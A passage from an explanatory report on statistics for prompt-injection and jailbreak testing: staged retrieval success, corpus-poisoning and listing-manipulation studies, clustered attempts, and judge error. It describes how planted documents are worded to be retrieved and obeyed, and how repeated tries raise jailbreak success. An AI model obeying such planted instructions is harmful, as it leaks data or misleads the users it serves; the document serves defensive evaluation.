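Supporters of success rates and supporters of limits agree on much of the practical advice. Both accept that models can't reliably separate instructions from other text and that a clean test doesn't prove an assistant immune. They would also rerun known attacks after every update and remove any access the assistant doesn't need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include developers that publish success rates, recommends isolating agents from other systems, giving them as few privileges as possible and watching for unusual behaviour. The NCSC gives similar advice and adds a condition for release that doesn't depend on a success rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

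The two sides disagree about the harm that is still possible after a company has applied its limits. If the company could tolerate the worst of that harm even if every attack worked, as it might with $500 a day in false refunds, it can release the assistant without a precise success rate. If the worst harm is the theft of its merger plans, supporters of success rates would release the assistant once tests showed that the theft was unlikely enough. Willison's argument implies that, before release, the company should remove the assistant's access to the plans, its access to text written by outsiders, or its ability to send information out.

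## Does the planted document reach the model?

Most of the benchmarks described earlier are pasted-in tests, which skip the search and give the planted text straight to the model. In an end-to-end test, the tester adds the document to a real index, asks an ordinary question and checks whether the harm occurs. Testers disagree about which method to use. The two can give very different rates for the same attack, and either can give the higher one.

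### Splitting the success rate into stages

For an attack to work, the search must return the planted document, the reranker must keep it and the model must obey it. The probability of all three is a product:

success = P(retrieved) × P(kept, if retrieved) × P(obeyed, if kept)

Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions on the subject of a planted document. The search returns it for 300 of them, the reranker keeps it for 240 of those, and the model obeys it 12 times:

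0.30 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 1.2%

Testing the same attack by pasting the document into the prompt would give 5%. Both figures are correct, but the 1.2% could rise to 5% without any change in the model if the attacker rewrote the document so that the search always returned it and the reranker always kept it.

Every rate after the first must be conditional, meaning that testers calculate it only from the cases that passed the earlier stages. The reason is visible in a public contest that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant. To win, an email had to reach the model, escape the defences and make the assistant send a particular message. The first phase produced these counts:

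| Stage | Emails left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | – |
| Retrieved | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not detected | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant used its email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Message fully correct | 3,000 | 42% |

Overall, 0.8% of the emails were retrieved, escaped detection and made the model produce the correct message. Emails that worked well on the model were easier to detect. About 12% of the detected emails made the model produce the correct message, compared with 1.7% of the undetected ones. A tester who ignored this difference would multiply the 98% retrieved by the 50% undetected and by the 6.7% of all retrieved emails that produced a correct message, and would get 3.3%, four times the true rate.

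The 98% is also a poor guide to how well a search keeps attacks out. In two of the contest's four levels, the user asked for a summary of the latest emails, so the planted one was always included. In the other two, the user asked about a particular subject, and the planted email was included only if the search selected it over others. Requests in an office differ in the same way. If an employee asks for a summary of the week's supplier emails, a planted email will enter the context whatever it contains, so the retrieval rate for that scenario is close to 100%.

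Some assistants search several times before they answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that each search is another chance to pick up injected content. If each search had an independent 30% chance of returning the planted document, three searches would return it at least once 66% of the time. Searches for one task usually overlap, so the real increase is probably smaller.

### How often a search returns the document

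Chang, Bao and colleagues ran the widest test of the retrieval stage in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security, 2026). They took 100 questions from each of 11 public search collections, the largest with 8.8 million passages. For each question they planted one document and checked whether it ranked in the top five results.

When the document contained only the attacker's instruction, the search never returned it. No retrievals in 100 questions gives an upper confidence bound on the retrieval rate of 3% for each collection, and none in 1,100 gives 0.27% for the whole mixture. But every test used the same instruction, which was to answer "Yes" to whatever the user had asked. It was unrelated to the questions, so a search for relevant text would not be expected to return it.

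The researchers then used a program to add a few words that brought the document's vector closer to the question's. With five to ten added tokens (words or pieces of words), the search returned the document almost every time in seven of the collections. In two others, MS MARCO and ArguAna, about 15 tokens typically brought the rate above 80%. The program needed only to send text to the embedding model and get vectors back, which cost as little as $0.21 per question.

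The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, because the planted one had to displace one of the five best matches. A company whose files answer a question thoroughly is therefore harder to attack on that question than one with little on the subject. The attack also works better if the attacker knows which embedding model the company uses. A document worded for one small open model was retrieved only 10% of the time with OpenAI's embedding model.

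In an earlier study, *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) ran one of the first end-to-end tests, with 119 questions and 3,000 unrelated background documents. Even without extra words to improve their ranking, planted articles containing a false answer to the question led the system to give that answer 19% of the time, and a mixture of the false and true answers another 18.5%.

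The two results are compatible because the planted articles in *Rag 'n Roll* were about the question, while the instruction in Chang and colleagues' later study was not. An attacker who hides an instruction in a believable price quotation is closer to the *Rag 'n Roll* case, so Chang and colleagues' result of zero should not reassure a company that receives such quotations every day.

De Stefano and colleagues also tried attacks designed to raise a document's rank. Most succeeded about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if mixed answers counted as successes. A higher rank did not reliably produce a false answer, because the model also received genuine passages that contradicted the planted one.

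An attacker may not need to know much about the question either. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted documents that contained a few words from each question. For 162 long scientific questions, two randomly chosen words got a planted document into the top ten 39.5% of the time, and four words did so 89.5% of the time. The attacker's task was easier than in Chang and colleagues' study because there were five planted documents per question, ten places to fill and only about 5,000 genuine documents. The study measured only retrieval, so these rates are not attack success rates. An attacker may be able to guess a few words of a question, as a supplier can guess that a company's purchasing staff will ask about "payment terms".

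### What happens between the search and the answer

Chang and colleagues did not test their attack against a reranker or against a search that combines meaning with keywords. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, included a reranker and followed each attack through three stages. They studied a shopping assistant and seven ways for a seller to alter a product listing so that the assistant recommends it. Each stage had a yes-or-no indicator:

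- retrieval survival, if the altered listing was in the search's top ten
- reranking exposure, if the reranker put it in the top five, which went to the model
- generation success, if the product appeared among the model's three recommendations

The experiments used 200 questions with a keyword search and 200 with an embedding search. In the main test, the listing ranked tenth before it was altered. Afterwards it stayed in the top ten 79.9% of the time on average, so the attack text itself pushed about one listing in five out of the results.

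The next table gives the results for the embedding search. The study reports the share of all questions that passed each stage, and dividing each share by the one before it gives the conditional rates. For the last column, the researchers skipped the search and gave the altered listing directly to the reranker.

| Attack | Retrieved | Kept, if retrieved | Recommended, if kept | End to end | Search skipped |
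|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to override the task | 68.0% | 37.5% | 68.6% | 17.5% | 46.0% |
| Persuasion written as a review | 95.0% | 64.7% | 76.4% | 47.0% | 58.5% |
| Persuasion written as reasoning | 98.5% | 73.6% | 81.4% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| Text improved by a branching search | 87.0% | 52.3% | 90.1% | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Three attacks using the model's internals, average | 77.0% | 6.1% | 25.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

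The fixed instruction lost most of its effect because it diluted the listing's description. The reasoning attack did slightly better with the search than without it, probably because its text repeated the shopper's question. With 200 questions, this 4.5-point gain could easily be due to chance, though a smaller gain also appeared with the keyword search. The three attacks in the last row hardly worked even without the search, so retrieval doesn't explain their failure.

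Rerankers can also help an attacker. In a separate comparison without a fresh search, adding a reranker raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points because it moved altered listings up the list. Passing on only the reranker's top five listings lowered the rate by 4.6 points. The researchers used the same small model, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and recommender, and text that leads a model to rank a listing higher may well also lead it to recommend that listing. A different kind of reranker could produce a different result.

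The 79.9% is the chance that a listing stays in the top ten, because the listings tested were relevant products that had already ranked there. An outsider's document would first have to reach the top ten, and the figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

### The case for pasting the document in

A pasted-in test needs no index, and every run tests the model's resistance. In the example with rates of 30%, 80% and 5%, the planted document would reach the model in only 24 of every 100 end-to-end runs. The pasted-in test is also the fairer way to compare two models, because both receive the same text.

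Supporters of the pasted-in test also value it as a cautious measure. The end-to-end rate is the pasted-in rate multiplied by two numbers that can't exceed 1, so it can't be higher than the pasted-in rate as long as the document and the text around it are the same. The company then doesn't have to guess how good attackers will become at getting documents retrieved.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) took a published attack that plants false answers and ran it against a simple system with no chunking or reranking. With GPT-4o, it succeeded 88.2% of the time. When they added chunking and a reranker, the rate fell to 13.25%. A tester who stopped there could have concluded that those two steps removed 85% of the danger. But when the researchers designed a new attack to account for both steps, it succeeded 92.2% of the time against the full system.

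The older attack failed because chunking scattered its text and the reranker preferred passages that answered the question by themselves. An attacker who knows about these obstacles can get around them without much difficulty. An end-to-end test with badly placed documents therefore overstates how safe the product is against better-placed ones.

### The case for testing end to end

Employees use the whole product, and testing the model alone can't show whether a change to the search, the chunk size or the reranker has made that product safer. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks skip most of the steps a real attack has to complete. In their contest, fewer than 1% of submissions completed every step, although the participants knew how the search and the defences worked.

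The pasted-in rate isn't always the cautious one, either. Chang and colleagues planted single emails in an employee's mailbox from the Enron collection, a large set of real company emails, and asked ten ordinary questions about its contents, five times each. They then compared the results with a version in which the instruction was already in the context:

| Model and harm | Pasted in | End to end, highest rate |
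|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, runs the attacker's code | 4% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini, copies the instruction into outgoing emails | 83% | 64% |
| GPT-4o in a team of agents, runs the attacker's code | 58% | 80% |

In the first row, the search returned the planted email every time, so retrieval can't explain the difference, and the model must have obeyed the instruction more often. The emails in the end-to-end test contained extra words that matched the question, which may have made the instruction look more relevant, and the model also received genuine emails alongside them. Each rate comes from only 50 runs on ten questions, so the size of each gap is uncertain. Even so, a pasted-in test gives an upper limit on the attack's success rate only for the document and context that the testers pasted.

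Testers can avoid most of this problem by recording what the search delivers. They plant a document written so that the search will retrieve it, ask the question once, save the complete context that reaches the model, and then run the model on that context many times. This takes little more work than a test that pastes the planted text straight into the context, and the text sits among the passages that would surround it in real use.

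### Carrying the uncertainty into the product

If a team runs every trial from the question to the harm, it can ignore the stages and calculate the exact bound as before. Measuring the stages separately can be more efficient, because a search takes much less compute than running the model.

Suppose the search returned the planted document for 90 of 300 questions, and the reranker kept it for 72 of those 90. The team then saved contexts containing the document and ran the model on them 400 times, and it obeyed 20 times. The estimate is again 1.2%. To combine the errors, the team can work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a stage with *s* successes in *n* trials, the variance of the logarithm of the rate is roughly 1/*s* − 1/*n*, and the variances of separately measured stages add up:

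| Stage | Result | 1/*s* − 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 90 of 300 | 0.0078 |
| Kept | 72 of 90 | 0.0028 |
| Obeyed | 20 of 400 | 0.0475 |
| Total | | 0.0581 |

The square root of the total is 0.241, so the upper confidence bound is

1.2% × e^(1.645 × 0.241) ≈ 1.8%

Over four-fifths of the variance comes from the model stage, so more searches would barely narrow the bound. If the team had used its 400 model runs for end-to-end trials instead, it would have expected about five successes, and five would give an upper bound of 2.6%.

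The logarithm method cannot be used when a stage has no successes, because 1/*s* is then infinite. The team can instead calculate an upper bound for each of the three stages and multiply them. Giving each bound an error allowance of 1.67% keeps the total at 5%. If the model obeyed in none of 300 runs, the three bounds would be about 36%, 88% and 1.36%, and their product 0.43%. If the team instead assumed that every planted document gets through the search and the reranker, the same 300 runs would give a bound of 1.0%. The 0.43% bound holds only while attackers' documents are no easier to find than the ones in the test.

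### How many questions the retrieval stage needs

The margin-of-error formula works well here because retrieval rates are often far from zero. Measuring a rate near 30% to within five percentage points takes 323 questions, while a margin of ten points takes at most 97. The 100 questions per collection in Chang and colleagues' study are therefore enough to distinguish a document that the search almost never returns from one that it almost always returns, but not a retrieval rate of 75% from one of 80%.

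Low retrieval rates take many more questions to measure, because a relative error in one stage's rate produces the same relative error in the product of the stages. With 300 questions and a retrieval rate of 30%, the standard error is about 9% of the rate. If the rate is 3%, the search will return the document only about nine times in 300, and the standard error is a third of the rate. Reducing it to 9% would take about 4,200 questions, which is still practical because none of them requires the model to write an answer.

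Testers should use different questions, preferably ones employees have asked, because repeating a question usually produces the same ranking. They also need to record what the assistant searches for, since it may not be what the user typed. Chang and colleagues' email assistants often rewrote the user's question before searching. In one task, a planted email that repeated the user's wording ranked among the top five results only 56% of the time.

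Which rate to report depends on the claim that the company wants to make:

| Claim | Rate needed | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| One model resists planted instructions better than another | Obeyed, if kept | Same saved contexts for both models |
| The search and reranker keep attacks out | Retrieved and kept | Real index, documents written to be found |
| The attacks in the test set rarely work on the product | End to end | Real index, ordinary questions |
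| A well-prepared outsider will rarely succeed | Obeyed, with retrieval treated as certain | Strongest known attacks in saved contexts |

When outsiders can write to the index and the harm is serious, the company needs the last claim to decide on release. It can't control how well an attacker writes a document, and text that gets a document retrieved is easy to write. A lower end-to-end rate can justify more confidence only if the testers tried hard to get their documents retrieved. The company should still run some end-to-end trials, because a saved context leaves out what the assistant does before and after it, such as a second search that brings in another planted document.

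## What counts as one independent trial?

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 describes a test of the model as a web-browsing assistant. Professional testers attacked it in 129 scenarios, making ten attempts in each, and a program checked whether any attempt had succeeded. No attempt succeeded with auto mode switched on. The upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 0.23% if each of the 1,290 attempts counts as a trial, but about 2.3% if each scenario does.

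Both bounds can be correct, but they support different claims. If testers kept repeating the attacks in these same 129 scenarios, the average success rate per attempt would be at most 0.23%. This holds even if some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, as long as the attempts within each scenario are independent. The 2.3% is an upper limit on the share of new scenarios of the same kind in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. It also limits the success rate per attempt in new scenarios, because that rate can't be higher than that share.

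A company about to release an assistant needs the claim about new scenarios, because its employees won't be repeating Anthropic's 129. Even the 2.3% figure depends on those scenarios resembling a random sample of the situations the company cares about, but Anthropic selected them so that the model would always see the attack.

The results without safeguards show why 1,290 attempts aren't equivalent to 1,290 scenarios. About 48 attempts succeeded, or 3.7%. If these successes had been spread at random, about 41 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 11 did. Successes were even more concentrated when Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and all 15 or so successes came from a single scenario. Treating the 2,800 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the success rate, but finding one vulnerable scenario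 out of 14 is compatible with almost 30% of scenarios being vulnerable.

Published results sometimes mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. The report describes five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts, but counts the four prompts that produced at least one harmful response. The success rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response is unknown, because those four prompts could have produced anywhere from four to 20 harmful responses out of 1,640.

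### Correlation within groups

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly results from the same scenario agree. It is 0 when attempts in one scenario are no more alike than attempts in different scenarios, and 1 when all attempts in a scenario have the same result, so that a second attempt adds no information. If attempts succeed with overall probability *p* and the first attempt in a scenario succeeds, the second succeeds with probability *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). With an overall rate of 1% and ρ = 0.5, that probability is about 50%.

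The effect on the sample size follows from the variance. A single attempt has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which can be called *v*, and two attempts in the same scenario have covariance ρ*v*. With *m* attempts in a scenario there are *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the number of successes is

*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v*

Independent attempts would have a variance of only *mv*. Dividing one by the other gives the design effect:

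design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For 100 scenarios with ten attempts each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000/5.5, or about 182, which means the 1,000 attempts give as much information about the average rate as 182 independent trials. More attempts per scenario would hardly raise this number, because one scenario can never give more information than 1/ρ independent trials, which here is two.

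Correlations this high are common in tests of language models, although the published figures come from tasks other than prompt injection. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They found correlations of 0.50 to 0.71 for questions that require searching several documents and 0.30 to 0.77 for general tasks with tools. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an even stronger effect for models that repeatedly grade the same answer. On one benchmark, ten gradings were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

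Scenarios can also be related to one another. If testers write 1,000 attacks from 40 templates, with 25 attacks in each family, even a correlation of 0.1 within families gives a design effect of 3.4 and reduces the effective sample size to about 294. On a reading test that asked many questions about each passage, Miller found that the usual formula gave standard errors three times too small because it treated the questions as unrelated. Testers should therefore group results at the highest level where trials share something that could affect their outcomes, which may be the attack template rather than the scenario.

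A large number of runs can cover few distinct situations. *The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, reports 2,250 runs of an attack on a log-summarising assistant, of which 362 (16.1%) succeeded. The runs covered five models under nine conditions, with about 50 runs for each combination, and the user's question was always the same. In two of the conditions, the search never returned the planted log, so the attack could not succeed. A company planning to use one of the five models would have evidence from only nine situations.

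### New scenarios or more repeats

With *N* scenarios and *m* attempts in each, the variance of the measured rate has two parts:

variance = *B*/*N* + *W*/(*Nm*)

*B* is the variance between scenarios, which arises because some are more vulnerable than others. *W* is the average variance within a scenario, which arises because the same attack can fail once and work the next time. The correlation ρ is *B*/(*B* + *W*). If the total number of attempts, *Nm*, is fixed, so is the second part. Only the first part depends on how the team divides the attempts, and it shrinks as the number of scenarios grows.

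The next table divides 1,000 attempts in five ways, for a true rate of 3% and ρ = 0.5:

| Scenarios | Attempts in each | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.54 points |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | 0.66 points |
| 200 | 5 | 333 | 0.93 points |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 1.26 points |
| 20 | 50 | 39 | 2.72 points |

The calculation treats a new scenario as free apart from the attempt itself, but someone has to write it and check it. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, include this cost. In terms of ρ, their formula for the best number of attempts per scenario is

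*m* = √[(1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new scenario / cost of an attempt]

If each scenario uses as much of the budget as 25 attempts and ρ = 0.5, the optimal number of attempts per scenario is five. A budget equivalent to 3,000 attempts then covers 100 scenarios with five attempts each, for an effective sample size of 167. With ten attempts per scenario, the same budget covers about 86 scenarios and the effective sample size falls slightly, to 156. With one attempt per scenario, it covers 115 scenarios, for an effective sample size of 115, almost a third less than with five.

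There is a limit to how much repeats can reduce the uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For a typical model, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Repeats may help more elsewhere, because the study used a setting that makes a model's answers less random than usual. With ρ = 0.5, repeats could narrow the interval by at most 29%.

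If the team has run out of scenarios, it can vary the wording before repeating any unchanged. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the plan for a multiple-choice benchmark uses all the available questions before adding new versions of the prompts. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in that benchmark.

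Some estimands can't be measured without repeats. For example, estimating success within *k* attempts requires them because single attempts don't show how quickly the risk grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One was less successful on the first attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise found that the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks, and that a model could refuse a request once and later comply when it was repeated word for word.

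If the claim is about a fixed list of scenarios, such as the known attacks a company reruns after each update, only repeated runs of each scenario can improve precision. Differences between scenarios are then part of what is being measured, and only the randomness within each scenario adds error. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval calculated as if all runs were independent was about half as wide as it should be for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for claims about the fixed list.

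### What 50 repeats of each attack revealed

In 2025, Freenor and colleagues ran 384 attacks 50 times each to compare individual attacks. Most had success rates near zero, while a smaller group worked much more often. Running each attack once would have estimated the same average but couldn't have separated the two groups, because an attack from either group can succeed or fail on a single run.

An average success rate of 5% could mean that 5% of the attacks always work and the rest never do, or that every attack works 5% of the time. In the first case, the company can remove all the risk that the test found by fixing the specific weaknesses those attacks exploit, but in the second, there is no particular weakness to fix.

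Freenor and colleagues also searched for pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different success rates. They had a language model use these pairs to revise the instructions for generating attacks. The new attacks succeeded more often than those based on pairs whose results differed on a single try. A company could use the same comparison to find which phrase in a planted document makes an attack work.

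But the experiment's 19,200 runs estimated the average rate less precisely than 19,200 different attacks would have. If ρ were 0.5, the runs would be equivalent to about 753 independent trials, roughly twice the 384 from running each attack once.

### Estimating ρ from a pilot

Two attempts per scenario are enough for a first estimate. If *d* is the share of scenarios in which the two attempts have different results, then

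ρ ≈ 1 − *d*/[2*p*(1 − *p*)]

The denominator is how often two independent attempts would disagree. Suppose a team runs each of 200 scenarios twice. Both attempts succeed in six scenarios, exactly one succeeds in eight, and neither succeeds in the other 186. The overall success rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%, and the attempts disagree in 8 of 200 scenarios, so *d* is 4%. Independent attempts with the same success rate would disagree 9.5% of the time, so ρ is about 1 − 4/9.5, or 0.58.

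With more attempts per scenario, the team can estimate the two variances separately. The estimate of *W* is the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × *m*/(*m* − 1) across scenarios, where p̂ is each scenario's measured rate. The estimate of *B* is the variance of those measured rates minus *W*/*m*, the part due to chance within scenarios.

Researchers disagree about how many repeats a pilot needs. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half their problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, but they want to report the correlation itself as a result. A team planning a sample size needs less precision. With ten attempts per scenario, using 0.5 when the correlation is really 0.6 makes an interval only about 7% too narrow.

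The greater difficulty is that a pilot may produce too few successes to estimate ρ. In the example, all the information about ρ comes from 14 scenarios. If the true rate were 0.5%, the team would expect only two successes in the whole pilot and would learn almost nothing about how they cluster. To get more successes, it could run the pilot on a less protected version of the assistant, but the correlation may change once the defences are on.

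Testers can build repeat runs into the main test. With a budget of 1,100 runs for 880 coding tasks, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, run every task once and a random quarter of the tasks a second time. If repeated runs of a task always agree, one run per task gives the exact average for the list, but testers need the second runs to check whether they agree. In 15 of 16 configurations, this design gave narrower intervals than choosing all 1,100 runs at random. The design's guarantee covers the fixed list of tasks and depends on choosing the repeats before seeing any results. A tester who repeats only the scenarios where an attack has worked would get a distorted estimate.

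### Intervals for grouped results

The simplest method records one result per scenario, whether any of its *m* attempts succeeded, and applies the exact binomial interval to those results. It requires no estimate of ρ, but it treats a scenario where one attempt in ten succeeded the same as one where all ten did.

A team can estimate the success rate per attempt with a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and two parameters, *a* and *b*, set its shape. The average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation between attempts at the same scenario is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Software finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed counts most likely, and the interval contains the average rates that fit the counts nearly as well. With an average rate of 3.7% and a correlation of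 about 0.6, the expected number of scenarios with a success is 11 of 129, the number Anthropic observed for Opus 5 without safeguards.

Feng and colleagues fitted this model to 100 attempts per request and predicted success within 1,000 attempts with an average error under two percentage points. A single beta curve can fit poorly when most attacks never work and a few work about half the time. Freenor and colleagues suggest combining several curves, one for each peak in the data.

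Another method is to bootstrap whole groups. The program draws 129 scenarios at random from the 129 tested, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten attempts from each. It calculates the success rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of those rates as the upper bound. A two-level version also redraws the attempts within each chosen scenario. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared the two methods in simulations with 20 groups of about 30 results each, after a small adjustment for rates near 0 or 1. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 91.7% of the time with whole groups and 94.7% with the two-level version. With only about three results per group, the two-level intervals were wider than necessary.

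Both versions need successes in a reasonable number of groups. In the computer-use test, where all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, 35% of the redrawn samples would contain no successes. Formulas for grouped standard errors also tend to give values that are too small with few groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum.

Teams without specialised software can put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. Anglin recommends first reducing that size slightly further to allow for the number of groups. For Opus 5 without safeguards, treating all attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of 2.8% to 4.9%, while using a correlation of 0.6 and Anglin's correction gives 1.8% to 7.4%. Anglin's simulations used average rates of about 90%, which is equivalent to 10% with successes and failures swapped, so they offer less support for the method at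 rates near zero.

### Why the exact interval needs real trials

Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. The Wilson formula needs only a rate and a variance, and the design effect corrects the variance. The exact interval requires whole numbers of successes and independent trials, but with a design effect of 5.5, ten successes in 1,000 attempts would become 1.8 successes in 181.8 trials.

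The correlation also doesn't determine the chance of a run with no successes. In a test of 100 scenarios with ten attempts each, no successes and a known correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 181.8 trials. Putting that into the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1.6%, while a beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives 1.0%. If a few scenarios are vulnerable half the time and the rest are immune, the correlation is again about 0.5, but the bound is 1.5%. Using the effective sample size is too cautious in both cases, but by different amounts. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside one from a model that accounts for the grouping.

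### When no scenario shows a success

A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, because the results are identical whether or not the attempts are related. The bootstrap also fails, as it does for ungrouped results. Anglin proposes adding an invented group with one success and one failure before resampling. For the browser test, this gives an upper bound of about 0.24% if the program pools all the attempts, but about 1.2% if it averages the scenarios' rates. Because the bound depends mostly on that choice, this method isn't a sound basis for a release decision.

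A team can instead calculate the bound for several values of ρ. For no successes in 129 scenarios of ten attempts, the beta-binomial model gives these bounds on the success rate per attempt in new scenarios:

| Assumed ρ | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23% |
| 0.3 | 0.54% |
| 0.6 | 0.96% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2.3% |

A correlation of 0.6, the value from the run without safeguards, would support a bound of about 1%. But auto mode adds software that checks incoming text and proposed actions, and these checks could easily make the results within a scenario more alike. If they reliably block most attacks and reliably miss a few, the correlation will be close to 1. The 2.3% bound is the safe choice when the team has no good evidence about ρ, because no correlation can push the bound higher.

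Lowering that safe bound requires more scenarios. With 299 independent scenarios, one attempt in each and no successes, the bound on the success rate per attempt would be 1%, whatever the value of ρ. This would take fewer than a quarter as many runs as Anthropic's browser test, but it would mean writing another 170 scenarios.

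## Can the scoring and the comparison be trusted?

The bounds in the earlier sections assume that the judge scores every attempt correctly. A test of 299 scenarios with no recorded successes supports a 1% bound only if the judge missed no successful attacks. Comparing two assistants also assumes that both success rates measure the same thing.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are sensible to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first condition, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix that.

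Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request, succeeded on 31% of requests. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, succeeded on 89%. But GCG had one try at each request, while Generation Exploitation had 392 (eight under each of 49 settings) and counted as a success if any response was harmful. A request that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries too, using the strings it produces during its search.

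They also tested whether the settings mattered. The success rate with one response per request stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but with 49 responses it rose as the settings became more random. Randomness gave a small chance of success to some requests that had almost never worked, which made at least one success likely over 49 tries.

Another study compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request but giving the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, those single tries succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues later ran the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at a setting that made the outputs very random, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but repetition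 alone could explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

All these cases are jailbreaks, so the attacker can retry at will. Someone who plants an email can't change the assistant's settings or pick the best of 392 responses. But the assistant may read the same email for many employees, and each reading is another attempt. Testers who want to show that a cleverly worded injection works better than a plain one should therefore give both the same number of attempts.

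Disputes over what counts as harm are less of a problem for injection tests than for jailbreak tests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten "political activities" requests in one jailbreak test set clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was meant to break. An injection test can define harm as a specific event, such as a confidential price reaching an outside server, but it has to be an event the user would object to. For example, an assistant that follows a supplier's request to mention its new catalogue may have done nothing wrong.

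### False alarms at low rates

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. If α is the true success rate, a share α of attempts succeed and 1 − α fail, so the rate the judge reports will on average be

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

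Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, and the judge flags 90% of successes and 1% of failures. In 10,000 attempts, the expected counts are:

| Outcome of the attack | Attempts | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 50 | 45 |
| Failed | 9,950 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 145 |

The judge is right about 99% of the time, but the measured rate of 1.4% is almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why this happens when events are rare. As a proportion of the true rate α, false alarms add about FPR/α, which is 2 here, while missed successes subtract only 0.1. With these error rates, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 9% and too low when it is above that.

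Solving the equation for α gives a correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

(1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.5%

The formula gives the exact true rate if the team knows the judge's error rates, but in practice the team has to estimate them from attempts that people have labelled. If people checked 500 failed attacks and the judge had flagged five of them, the 95% interval for the FPR would run from 0.33% to 2.3%. With the lower figure, the formula gives a true rate of about 1.2%, and with the higher one it gives a rate below zero. The team therefore can't tell from the corrected result whether the assistant has no weakness or fails more than 1% of the time.

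*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, the formula divides by their difference, 0.5, which doubles any error in the measured rate.

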